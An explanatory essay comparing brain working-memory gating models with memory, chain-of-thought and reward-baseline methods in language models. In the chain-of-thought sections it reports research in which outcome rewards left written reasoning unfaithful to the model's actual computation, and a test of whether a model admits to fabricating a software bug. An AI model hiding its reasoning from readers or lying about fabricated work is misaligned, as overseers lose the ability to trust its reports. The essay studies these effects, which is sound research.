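Networks that could not blend often used less of their memory as the task got harder. Suppose such a network stores two of four colours correctly and is asked about one of the others. It guesses wrong, and the resulting dip in dopamine weakens the gating decisions that stored the two colours, although those decisions were useful. After enough failures, the network leaves some stripes empty, which Soni and Frank compare to giving up.

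How much this happens depends on the balance between dopamine bursts and dips. Soni and Frank varied the strength of each separately. The network did best with two bars when bursts and dips had about equal effect, and with three or four when bursts had somewhat more effect, because successes were rarer and it needed to learn more from each one. When dips were much stronger, even the blending network stopped using both stripes reliably. Soni and Frank suggest that some memory problems in Parkinson's disease, ADHD and schizophrenia could come from poorly learned gating rather than a lack of space, but their evidence comes from simulations, not tests on patients.

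More stripes did not solve the problem. A network with eight stripes and no blending opened an average of 2.53 output gates when it answered, compared with 1.08 in the two-stripe networks, so colours from other bars contaminated its reports. Soni and Frank conclude that the difficulty of learning to manage working memory may limit its capacity more than the number of neurons does. The networks started from random weights and learned over 50,000 trials, whereas people can do the task after hearing the instructions. But Soni and Frank also cite some human evidence for the role of reward, from experiments by Nassar and colleagues in which people adjusted how much they chunked according to feedback.

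### Language models with a memory of fixed size

The analogy becomes much closer when developers take away most of the context. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes a family of methods in which a language model learns from reward what to write into a limited buffer. In one of these, *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the model reads a long document in chunks of 5,000 tokens. After each chunk, it replaces its memory with a new one of up to 1,024 tokens. At the end, it answers using only the question and the final memory, and a program checks the answer. Every rewrite of the memory in a rollout receives the same advantage, measured against the group average, as in GRPO.

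Yu and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of questions that the larger version and the model it started from each answered correctly. The starting model received the document directly.

| Document length in tokens | MemAgent, 14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 80 | 75 |
| 112,000 | 81 | 45 |
| 896,000 | 76 | 2 |
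| 3.5 million | 71 | Not tested |

At 3.5 million tokens, a fact from the first chunk has to survive about 700 rewrites of the memory. In documents of up to 448,000 tokens, the position of the key facts (start, middle or end) made no consistent difference. The scores are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 questions per length. Gaps of a few points could therefore be chance, but the collapse of the starting model is far too large to be explained that way.

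Before reinforcement learning, the same memory-rewriting procedure helped on these documents, but accuracy still fell substantially as they grew longer. On a set of shorter and denser documents, the procedure helped little or made things worse. Training with reward therefore improved how the model used its memory, beyond what the procedure contributed.

*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a model that searches for information over many turns. On each turn, the model writes an internal state, which combines notes and reasoning, and then a search query or an answer. The software deletes the earlier states, queries and search results. Training rewarded correct answers, with no bonus for a short memory. Zhou and colleagues trained the model on tasks that combined two questions and tested it on tasks that combined up to sixteen. The table gives the average number of exactly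 correct answers per task.

| Questions per task | MEM1, 7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the same deletions | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 1.87 | 0.97 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

With sixteen questions, MEM1's context peaked at about 1,040 tokens on average, and the larger model's at about 3,840. But MEM1 got only 1.97 of the sixteen answers right, or 12 per cent, so it led at that length mostly because the other models failed. The comparison also does not separate the effect of limited memory from that of training, because the models that had learned from reward with their full context had practised on single questions, rather than on pairs as MEM1 had.

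Deletion alone does not teach a model what to keep. When Zhou and colleagues applied the same deletions to GPT-4o in a simulated web shop, its score fell from 25 to 14. In their examples, by contrast, the trained MEM1 kept separate notes for each question and updated them independently. These notes resemble separate stripes, although the model was free to arrange them in any way.

These agents also compress differently from Soni and Frank's network. The network blends colours, and a blended colour is slightly wrong, so it would earn nothing under an exact-match reward. The agents can save space without losing precision on the facts they need, because they store text and can discard nearly all of a document while keeping a name or a date intact.

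In MemAgent, the model has to copy a fact into every new memory to keep it, whereas a stripe holds its content unless a gate opens. *When to Memorize and When to Stop* (2026) narrows this gap by adding an update gate that determines whether a candidate memory replaces the old one. A second gate lets the model stop reading early. The update gate is the closest counterpart to input gating among these systems, but it covers the whole memory, as in the brain models that preceded stripes. Training also rewards correct gate settings directly, whereas PBWM has to learn its gates from the task's outcome. *Fine-Mem* (2026) and *Mem-T* (2026) likewise supplement the final reward with more detailed feedback on memory.

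### Does storage have to be scarce?

One prediction from the comparison is that reward shapes what a system stores only where storage is scarce, because a model that can always look back at everything gains little from learning what to keep. MemAgent and MEM1 fit this prediction, but both always work with tightly limited storage, so they can't show whether reward would also shape what a system stores when storage is plentiful.

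Soni and Frank's simulations count against a strict version of the scarcity explanation, because even in the brain model, reward can favour compression when there is enough room for every item. Their network did blend more as the number of bars grew, as scarcity would predict. But blending also helped when the network had four stripes for four bars, because reusing one stripe made the gates easier to learn.

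Two language-model systems separate storage from context. In *Memex(RL)* (2026), an agent moves old material into an indexed archive and can retrieve it later. Training penalised the agent when its working context grew beyond 8,000 tokens. On a modified version of ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, success rose more than 3.5-fold and the peak size of the working context fell by about 43 per cent. The agent also compressed its context about three times per task instead of 6.5. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) goes further and keeps the complete history in searchable form. A single reward for the whole episode still trains the agent's summaries, along with its searches and other actions.

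Neither system is short of storage, but each can read only a limited amount of context at once, and reward trains what it keeps there. The prediction therefore fits these results better if it is about limited context rather than limited storage. Even then, it applies only to text that preserves information. In ordinary RLVR, reward can also favour writing new results, such as partial sums, even when the model can still read the whole problem.

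A direct test would train the same model on the same documents with several memory limits and with no limit, and count how many irrelevant facts it writes down. Yu and colleagues varied MemAgent's memory from 256 to 4,096 tokens and found its accuracy fairly stable, but accuracy does not measure what the memory contained. If the model learns to be selective because memory is scarce, it should stop writing down irrelevant facts sooner under a tight limit than under a loose one. With no limit, it should stop only to the extent that those facts distract it when it reads.

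## Whether working memory corresponds to written text or to internal activity

The number of facts a language model writes down measures its working memory only if that memory is the written text. The comparison so far has mostly relied on this assumption, since it pairs prefrontal working memory with the context. But a transformer also keeps information internally, in the residual stream at the current position and in the keys and values of earlier positions. It can compute a partial sum there without writing it down, and it can write a partial sum that has no effect on its answer. RLVR acts on written tokens. If the reasoning happens internally, a gating model could correctly predict how reward changes the text and still be wrong about how it changes the reasoning.

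### Two candidates

| | Prefrontal memory in gating models | Residual stream, keys and values | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Graded firing | Graded vectors | Discrete tokens |
| Persistence | Lasts until a gate lets in something new | The residual stream starts afresh at each position; keys and values remain | Remains until software deletes it |
| Capacity | Three or four items | One vector of fixed size per position in each layer | The whole context window |
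| What writes | The cortex supplies content and a striatal gate admits it | Every layer adds to it | The program draws one token |
| What reads | Other brain areas, through an output gate | Later layers, at the same position or at later ones | The whole network from its first layer, and any person or program with access |
| Where reward acts | On the gate | On the parameters behind it, through the tokens the model writes | On the probability of each token |

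Internal activity resembles working memory more closely in form than written text does. The residual stream is graded and private, like prefrontal activity, and its content changes quickly. The stored keys and values may also have a counterpart in the brain. Some neuroscientists think short-lived synaptic changes can preserve an item without sustained firing until a cue reactivates it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, note that such synaptic memory has a known mathematical relationship to attention.

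The last row of the table supports the view that working memory corresponds to written text. In PBWM, trial and error takes place at the gate itself. A language model computes the same internal vectors whenever it is given the same text, so two rollouts on one prompt differ only because the program drew different tokens. Reward does change the internal vectors, since the gradient of a token's log-probability runs back through every layer that helped compute it, but training never tries one internal state against another. In a language model, the memory used to do the task may therefore differ from the memory whose contents reward selects, whereas in gating models they are the same.

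### What sampling discards

Suppose that halfway through a calculation, a model assigns a probability of 60 per cent to "12" as the next token and 40 per cent to "13", and the program draws "13". The text now contains the same "13" it would contain if the model had given that token a probability of nearly 100 per cent. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, whereas a residual stream of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each takes up about 33,000 bits. Much of that space may be redundant, but the reduction is still drastic.

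The 12 may not be completely lost, because the keys and values from the position that produced the 13 are still there, and later positions can read traces of the alternative from them. But information can only move up through the layers this way. Layer 20 reads keys and values computed from the output of layer 19, so a result that first appears in layer 30 is available only to layers 31 and above, however many positions later. In a model with 36 layers, a chain of dependent steps can therefore pass through at most 36 layers unless a sampled token carries a result back to layer 1.

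Long calculations need text because the network's depth is limited. Gurnee and colleagues describe writing as a model's only way to extend its deliberation beyond that depth. The brain can sustain a thought through recurrent connections, without putting it into words. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) regard the lack of such recurrence in language models as a key difference from the brain, but note that producing tokens also creates a loop. On this view, the chain of thought partly substitutes for the connections that sustain prefrontal activity, but each pass through the loop carries very little information.

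Latent reasoning removes this restriction by letting a model reason in continuous vectors. Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced one such method, Coconut, in 2024. During the reasoning phase, the program skips sampling and feeds the last layer's vector back in as the next input. The vector returns to layer 1, as a token would, but it could carry both the 12 and the 13.

Reasoning in vectors instead of written text is closer to prefrontal activity in form, but harder to train by trial and error. The policy-gradient rule needs the log-probability of the action taken, and a vector that the network computes without any randomness has no such probability. Adding noise would let the model try different vectors and let reward favour the better ones, which would make the procedure more like gating. Without noise, reward can still adjust the vectors through the gradient of the answer's tokens, but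 the model explores only in what it writes.

### A workspace in the residual stream

Gurnee and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, looked for the internal counterpart of a thought that a person could put into words. They drew on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of its contents available to many specialised processes at once, and that people can report only this selection. Their method finds directions in the residual stream that tend to make a model say a particular word, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they computed an average over a thousand prompts:

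J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's residual stream at the same or a later position. J_ℓ gives the average effect of a small internal change on what the model is about to output. Combining J_ℓ with the matrix that converts the last layer into token scores gives one direction per token. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at a time, and the researchers call the space of such sparse combinations the J-space.

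When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the direction for "spider" was active in its middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer to match the new concept in 70 per cent of trials. A language model can therefore carry out a step of reasoning without writing it down, and the internal content affects the result.

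The J-space also has some of the properties of a gated memory. About 25 directions are active at once, far more than the number of items human working memory holds, but many of them represent related words. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were active at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. Animal words stayed active while a list continued with animals and disappeared within a few words after it switched to another category. A stripe likewise holds its content until something new replaces it.

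Whether information enters the J-space also depends on the task. The model has to track the number of characters in a line to know where to break it. This count did not appear in the J-space when the model was simply continuing a passage, but it did when researchers asked for the count. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties then changed the reported count from 46 to 65, but the same swap did not affect where the model broke lines. Information seems to enter the J-space when the model has to report it or use it flexibly, much as an input gate admits what a later response will need.

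It is still unknown what controls entry into the J-space. Reward is unlikely to have created this selective entry, since Gurnee and colleagues found a J-space in a model that had only been through pretraining. PBWM, by contrast, explains selective entry by learning from dopamine. PBWM also gives each content its own stripe, while the directions of the J-space overlap in the same units as everything else. The brain may separate contents less cleanly than PBWM does, since Dehaene and Naccache cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex that hint at overlapping codes.

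Working memory also has to hold information across a delay, and Dehaene and Naccache suggested a test of this. The model reads sequences in which the first word determines the last, such as "violin" and "river", with varying numbers of distractors in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired prediction of the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent. Attention can retrieve the first word from any distance, so the J-space may matter for using the word rather than storing it.

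These results call for caution, partly because the method can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, so it may exaggerate how far a model's internal memory consists of words. Anthropic also studied its own models and, according to its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, invited comments from Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory inspired much of the work. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* argues that the J-space is an unfalsifiable measure of consciousness. Even if that is right, the swaps are still evidence about reasoning, because they change the model's answer whether or not the model is conscious.

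### Cutting the chain of thought short

If a model can reason silently, its written reasoning might be doing nothing. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, who are not the team behind MemAgent, measured how much the text contributes before and after RLVR. They cut a chain of thought short after each of its T tokens in turn, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability p_k that it gave to its original answer after k tokens. The causal importance of reasoning is the average distance between these probabilities and the one after the full chain:

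CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, calculated here with base-2 logarithms, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 after the full chain. If it gave that answer a probability of 0.9 at an earlier cut, the divergence there is only 0.007. If it gave the answer 0.1, the divergence is 0.62. If the probability is 0.1 throughout the first half of the chain and 0.95 throughout the second, the chain scores 0.31.

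Their other measure, the sufficiency of reasoning, concerns readers outside the model. A program removes any explicit statement of the answer from the chain of thought, and a second language model then tries to work out the answer from what remains, once with the question and once without it. The chain counts as sufficient if both attempts agree. This standard is lenient because a chain can pass without containing every step.

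The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of short problem from the ReasoningGym collection, rewarding only the answer. Accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. In geometry problems, the trained model wrote out line equations and computed where the lines crossed. In problems requiring a series of operations on a matrix, its reasoning often shrank to a vague plan, even as its answers improved.

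A low score alone does not prove that the model ignored its text. If the model works out the answer in the first tenth of a chain and checks it in the rest, the chain scores only about 0.06 in the example above, however much the answer depended on that first tenth. Yu and colleagues therefore also trained the model to answer with no chain. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model did not need the text, since the two versions differed in final accuracy by only about 5 percentage points on average. Where either measure had ended high, the version with a chain did better by 18 points.

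It is harder to say how common this is in larger reasoning models. The researchers mostly chose tasks on which the small model already had some success, and those are the tasks it is most likely to be able to answer without text.

Two changes to the training made the text matter more. For eight tasks with scores near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on written reasoning from a stronger model, leaving out the final answers. With 64 examples, causal importance reached about 0.4 by the end of RLVR, compared with about 0.05 without examples. They also added either measure to the reward, which raised both measures and left accuracy about the same, so a model can come to depend on its text without solving more problems. An outcome reward does not reward this dependence unless it improves accuracy.

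### Notebook, inner speech or working memory

Useful chains of thought do not establish that text is working memory, and dispensable ones might suggest that it is not. A person multiplying two long numbers on paper will fail if someone takes the paper away halfway through, but the paper is not part of the person's prefrontal cortex. The person still has to read a few digits, combine them mentally and write down the result. A language model does much the same when it reads digits through attention, combines them in the residual stream and emits a token.

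Gurnee and colleagues found evidence for this division of labour when they removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position, across a band of layers. The most extensive removal reduced accuracy to nearly zero on questions that required an unspoken intermediate step. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. They conclude that the model had written down what it would otherwise have had to hold internally. This is what one would expect if the text works like a notebook, which reduces the load on working memory without replacing it.

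Chains of thought can also be compared to inner speech. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner proposes that language models could play the role of inner speech within a larger system that has separate modules for memory, perception and other faculties. He draws on a dispute between the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky about why young children talk to themselves. Piaget considered it an immature form of communication that does not develop into anything else. Vygotsky thought it helps children direct their attention and remember the order of steps, as when tying their shoes, and gradually turns into silent speech. The words are not the memory on either account, though on Vygotsky's they help to control it. Yu and colleagues' results resemble both accounts, since chains guide the answer on some tasks and merely accompany it on others.

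The main reply is that when a calculation has more dependent steps than the network has layers to carry them out, some of the results have to pass through text. Hanna and Corrado's test with partial sums shows how much a model can gain from this. In such calculations, only the text can preserve an intermediate result and feed it back into the computation from the start, so it makes sense to count the text as part of the whole system's working memory.

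But difficulty alone does not make a model use its text. The eight tasks that Yu and colleagues picked for their low scores included small sudokus and Go problems. With reward alone, average accuracy on the eight levelled off at about 30 per cent, and the model did not learn to reason usefully in its text despite the room for improvement. With enough worked examples beforehand, accuracy finished between about 50 and 63 per cent. A hard task makes useful text valuable, but the model has to produce some before reward can reinforce it. The difficulty at which a model needs text also rises as models improve. Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything, and 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in its J-space at successively later layers.

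### Does reward shape only the thoughts that are used?

Gating models suggest that reward should shape a thought only to the extent that the learner uses it, because opening a gate raises later reward only if the stored content goes on to guide a response. The policy-gradient rule gives the same result on average. Suppose a learner writes one of two filler words, with equal probability, before an answer that is right half the time whichever word it wrote. With a baseline of 0.5 and a learning rate of η = 1, each trial moves θ up or down by 0.25, and the average change is zero.

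The individual updates are not zero, however, so the choice of filler can drift. PBWM has the same weakness, as superstitious gating shows. An unused chain can also change when reward improves the answer, because the same parameters produce both. The prediction must therefore be narrowed to say that reward makes a thought more useful only if the learner uses it, but can alter an unused thought in any direction. The matrix problems fit this narrower prediction, since their chains changed a good deal and became less informative.

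Across the 40 tasks, causal importance before training correlated at 0.40 with causal importance afterwards. This is weak support, because some tasks may call for written steps at every stage. The eight tasks with worked examples provide a better test. Under the same reward, causal importance fell when the model started without examples and rose when it started with them. The examples also changed what the chains contained, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how much the model initially relied on the chains. It still shows that the same reward can raise or lower the causal importance of written reasoning, depending on the starting point.

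Even when the written text doesn't contribute to the answer, reward may still be shaping what the network computes internally. The models that Yu and colleagues trained without a chain improved about as much on the low-scoring tasks as those trained with one, so reward must have improved some internal computation. The models could have learned to carry out the missing steps internally, or to take a shortcut that avoids them. Reading the J-space before and after training could help distinguish these possibilities, because intermediate states of a matrix might become visible there if the models learned to carry out the steps, but should not if they learned a shortcut.

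Training a model to write certain text can change its internal activity even when it doesn't write that text. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in the middle of tasks and trained it to write reflections on ethical principles. When they then tested it without interruptions on whether it would admit to having fabricated a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-space directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22. The model was trained on examples rather than by reward, but the result suggests that RLVR could also change silent reasoning through the words a model learns to write.

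PBWM would not have predicted that the chain of thought would become less causally important, because a network that stopped using its memory would lose reward on the tasks PBWM was built for. But a language model with the whole problem in its prompt can stop using its chain of thought without losing reward, as long as it can compute the answer in a single forward pass.

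## Learned reward expectation and comparison within a group of answers

In the example of the two filler words, the learner compared each reward with a baseline of 0.5, which was the true average. A real learner has to estimate its baseline. In gating models of the brain, a critic learns it from rewards over a lifetime. Language models can learn one too, but the most common training method computes a new baseline for every prompt from the rewards of a handful of answers.

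The baseline removes the part of the reward that the learner would have received anyway. Suppose every answer in the filler example earned ten extra points, so that a wrong answer earned 10 and a right one 11. Without a baseline, each trial would push θ by 5 or 5.5 towards whichever word the learner had just written. With a baseline of 10.5, each trial pushes θ by 0.25, towards that word after a right answer and away from it after a wrong one.

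As in the letter task, the baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the learner's own actions. For a learner that stores a letter with probability p, this average is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(−p) = 0. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward changes the average update by −b times this average, which is zero for any b that doesn't depend on the action. A wrong or outdated baseline usually just makes learning noisier.

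### The critic in the brain

The simplest learned baseline comes from the delta rule, the equation behind the Rescorla–Wagner model. O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues (2007), in *PVLV*, write it in three parts:

δ = r − r̂

r̂ = Σ_i w_i x_i

Δw_i = ε δ x_i

Here r is the reward, r̂ the expected reward, x_i the activity of input i, w_i the weight that links this input to reward, and ε the learning rate. With a single cue, a reward of 1 and ε = 0.2, the expectation rises from 0 to 0.2, 0.36 and 0.49 over the first three trials and reaches 0.99 after twenty. The expectation is a running average of past rewards that gives recent ones the most weight.

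The delta rule explains why dopamine neurons stop responding to a reward that an animal has come to expect. It can't explain why they start responding to the cue, since no reward arrives at that moment. Temporal-difference learning explains this by using each estimate of value to update the one before it. On the first trial, only the moment just before the reward gains value. On the second, the moment before that gains a little, because it now leads to something valuable. If the cue comes ten steps before the reward, it gains nothing until the tenth trial, and with a learning rate of ε = 0.2 and no discounting, its first gain is about a ten-millionth of the reward. With enough repetition the cue gains the full value, but this works best when the same sequence of events recurs.

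Working memory tasks rarely have such a sequence. In 1-2-AX, any number of letters can come between a digit and the next target. PBWM therefore uses PVLV, short for "primary value, learned value", which splits the critic in two. One part learns by the delta rule to expect reward when it arrives, and cancels the dopamine burst that the reward would otherwise cause. The other part learns the value of cues and produces a burst when a cue appears. It learns directly from the reward, and only when reward is present or expected, so the absence of reward at the cue does not erase what it has learned.

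The cue must still be active when the reward arrives, either in view or held in working memory. PBWM's critic therefore depends on the working memory it helps train.

O'Reilly and colleagues compared PVLV with the simplest temporal-difference critic, placing up to 3, 6 or 12 distractors between a cue and a possible reward. As delays grew and rewards became rarer, the temporal-difference critic stopped producing a reliable burst at the cue. PVLV still produced one with up to 12 distractors and a reward on one trial in ten. The comparison left out versions of temporal-difference learning with eligibility traces, so it was not entirely fair. These traces keep a fading record of recent events and can link a cue to a reward across some delays. O'Reilly and colleagues do not claim that every version would fail.

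### A critic for text

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the dominant algorithm for training language models by reward, also has a critic. This is a second network that reads the prompt and the text so far and estimates the reward to come. PPO then computes an advantage for each token t:

Â_t = Σ_k (γλ)^k δ_{t+k}

Each δ is a temporal-difference error, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily later errors count. At λ = 0, only the error at token t counts. If λ and γ are both 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the final reward minus the critic's estimate at token t.

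The critic's task is hard because it must evaluate texts it has never encountered. With a vocabulary of size |V| and responses of length H, there are |V|^H possible complete texts, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out in discussing learned reward models, which face the same problem.

Long chains of thought add another problem, because most of the information about the outcome has to reach tokens far from the end through the critic's intermediate estimates, which may be poor. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a common setting, the error at the end of a response keeps only 0.6 per cent of its weight in the advantage of a token 100 positions earlier.

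*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes one remedy, VC-PPO, which trains the critic before the policy starts to change and uses λ = 1 to train every estimate directly on the final reward. PVLV addresses a similar problem in a similar way. Both methods train earlier estimates directly on the reward instead of passing value back one step at a time.

Most developers dropped the critic. According to Shan and colleagues, an accurate critic for a large language model was too difficult and expensive to train. *CRAFT* (2026), which applies reasoning models to mobile networks, notes that PPO's critic is about as large as the policy and calls GRPO the de facto choice for training reasoning.

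### Eight answers to one prompt

GRPO samples a group of G responses to the same prompt, scores them, and gives response i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Every token in a response receives the same advantage. If two of eight responses are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct response gets 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58.

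| Correct responses out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | None wrong |

When all eight answers are correct, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so programs usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

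*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) treats the group mean as an approximation to the critic. The mean estimates how often the current model solves the prompt. With eight responses the estimate is rough, but it is always up to date and needs no second network.

GRPO also includes each response's own reward in the mean it subtracts, which slightly breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action. A related method, RLOO, compares each response only with the others. In the example with two correct responses, RLOO gives advantages of +0.86 for correct responses and −0.29 for incorrect ones, while GRPO without the division would give +0.75 and −0.25. RLOO's advantages are 8/7 times as large, so including the response in its own baseline changes the size of the update but not its direction.

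The division by the standard deviation is more controversial. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) describes it as a way to put prompts of different difficulty on the same scale. It also changes what training optimises. Let p be the model's success rate on a prompt. With very large groups, undivided advantages train the model to increase the average of p. Dividing by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), trains it to increase the average of 2 arcsin √p instead, because the derivative of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)). A gain from 0 to 10 per cent on one prompt then counts about 3.2 times as much as a gain from 45 to 55 per cent on another. The extra weight may be useful if rare successes reveal a new method, but it is risky if they are lucky guesses.

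*CATPO* (2026) credits Liu and colleagues (2025) with criticising both this normalisation and a second bias, which concerns length. The original GRPO objective divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong response with an advantage of −0.58 therefore contributes −0.0029 per token if it is 200 tokens long, but only −0.00029 if it is 2,000 tokens long. As a result, training penalises each token less in longer wrong responses and favours each token more in shorter correct ones. DAPO, a later variant, calculates the loss over tokens instead.

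GRPO also wastes the samples in any group whose responses all receive the same reward. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) shows that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the chance of this is p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate and G is the group size. For groups of eight, the chance is under 1 per cent when the success rate is 50 per cent, but 66 per cent when it is 95 per cent.

Training can make groups with identical rewards more common. *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026) studied models that choose among 16 combinations of tools for genomics questions. On two benchmarks, a policy that chose at random would almost never produce such a group in a sample of eight, while policies trained with GRPO would do so 13 to 16 per cent of the time.

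Dynamic sampling, another part of DAPO, replaces these groups with new ones until the rewards differ. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) calculates that one useful group takes an expected G/(1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G) responses, where G is the group size and p is the success rate. For a group of eight, that is about 24 responses at a success rate of 95 per cent and about 104 at 99 per cent.

### The return of the critic

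Shan and colleagues argue that earlier critics failed partly because they had to make each estimate in a single forward pass. Predicting whether a partial solution will succeed can require a long calculation, and even a larger network may have too few successive steps for it. In their tests, critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters made similar errors, and the results varied widely with the random seed.

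An alternative, GenAC, uses a language model as the critic. The critic writes out its reasoning about a partial solution, then rates the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and a running average of the policy's past rewards. Without training as a critic, even GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.164 without this information about the policy and 0.129 with it, compared with 0.051 for the trained critic with the same information. A model that judges mathematics well may still be a poor critic, because the chance of success depends on what this particular policy will do next.

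Shan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each method and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Baseline | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Group mean | 26.5 | 22.9 | 50.2 |
| RLOO | Mean of the other responses | 24.8 | 21.3 | 49.9 |
| VC-PPO | Critic that outputs a number directly | 25.8 | 21.7 | 50.4 |
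| GenAC | Critic that reasons first | 30.0 | 21.9 | 51.9 |

GenAC scored 1.7 points higher than GRPO on average, and it also scored higher when the researchers repeated the training with other random seeds. But its 3.5-point lead on AIME 2024 amounts to only about one of the 30 problems, and GRPO did slightly better on AIME 2025. GenAC also needs about 2.1 times as much computation per training step as standard PPO. It learned faster per step, but the table does not show which method is best for a fixed amount of computation.

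A learned baseline can be a running estimate of value rather than a large network. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces the comparison within a group with an estimate that persists from one training step to the next. In the paper's experiments, this method consistently outperformed GRPO on complex reasoning tasks.

Other results suggest that the choice of baseline matters less. *CATPO* cites work in which simpler REINFORCE-style baselines matched or exceeded GRPO. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that group baselines generally cannot replace a critic in standard reinforcement learning, but notes that PPO and REINFORCE also work unexpectedly well on language models. It concludes that GRPO's baseline design cannot be the only reason for the gains.

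### Memory beyond the prompt

An animal cannot repeat a situation exactly, because on the second attempt it remembers the first, and the world may have changed. To judge a single outcome, it needs an expectation from earlier experience. A program can give a language model exactly the same prompt any number of times, with no trace of earlier attempts in the context.

GRPO's baseline therefore contains no record of earlier rewards, so GRPO never compares the current answers with them. Doubling every reward in a group, or adding ten to each, would leave the advantages unchanged apart from the effect of the tiny constant. Past rewards influence the group mean only indirectly, because they have changed the parameters and therefore the answers the model now writes.

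The brain's expectation may be more than a running average. Dopamine often rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it already expects, which a simple critic does not predict. *A new dual-process theory solves the mystery of dopamine ramps* (Petrova, 2026) describes a model by Priestley and Akam that combines slowly learned values with faster estimates from an internal map. The slow values supply the current prediction, and the fast estimates contribute to the target it is compared with, so the gap between prediction and target grows near the goal. The model has been tested only in simulations, where it reproduced several earlier findings. In one, the ramp changed on the next attempt after the reward changed, even when the animal took a different route. If the model is right, a brain can revise some expectations by inference, without repeating the experience.

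### When the reward is fully expected

In both the brain models and GRPO, a fully expected reward produces no learning. In PVLV, the critic cancels the dopamine burst that the reward would otherwise cause. When O'Reilly and colleagues simulated Kamin's blocking procedure, in which a new cue is added to one that already predicts the reward, the new cue gained little value, and recordings from dopamine neurons show a matching pattern. In GRPO, when the model always solves a prompt, every response to it gets an advantage of zero.

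An experimenter could try Kamin's procedure on a language model by training it to solve problems with a hint until it never fails, then adding a second, redundant hint. GRPO should teach it almost nothing about the second hint. That result would not specifically support the striatal models, because any learner with an accurate baseline should behave the same way.

The two mechanisms differ when every answer in a group gets the same unexpected reward. A model that solves a prompt a quarter of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 10 per cent of groups. A critic that predicted a reward of 0.25 would give each failure an advantage of −0.25, but GRPO gives each one zero because it only compares rewards within the group. Likewise, if training on other problems suddenly enables the model to answer correctly all eight times on a prompt it has always failed, a critic that still predicted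 failure would give those answers positive advantages, while GRPO would again give them zero.

The prediction also needs qualifying for both brains and language models. *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy and colleagues, 2020) cites recordings in which a reward more than about four seconds after its cue still evoked a strong dopamine burst, even after extensive training. A brain may therefore keep learning from a predictable reward if the reward comes late enough. In language models, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that a group with identical rewards can still affect training when the program reuses the same responses several times. In GRPO with a penalty for moving away from the policy that generated the responses, such a group can pull the model back towards that policy, but it still gives no reason to prefer one response over another.

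### When rewards used to be better

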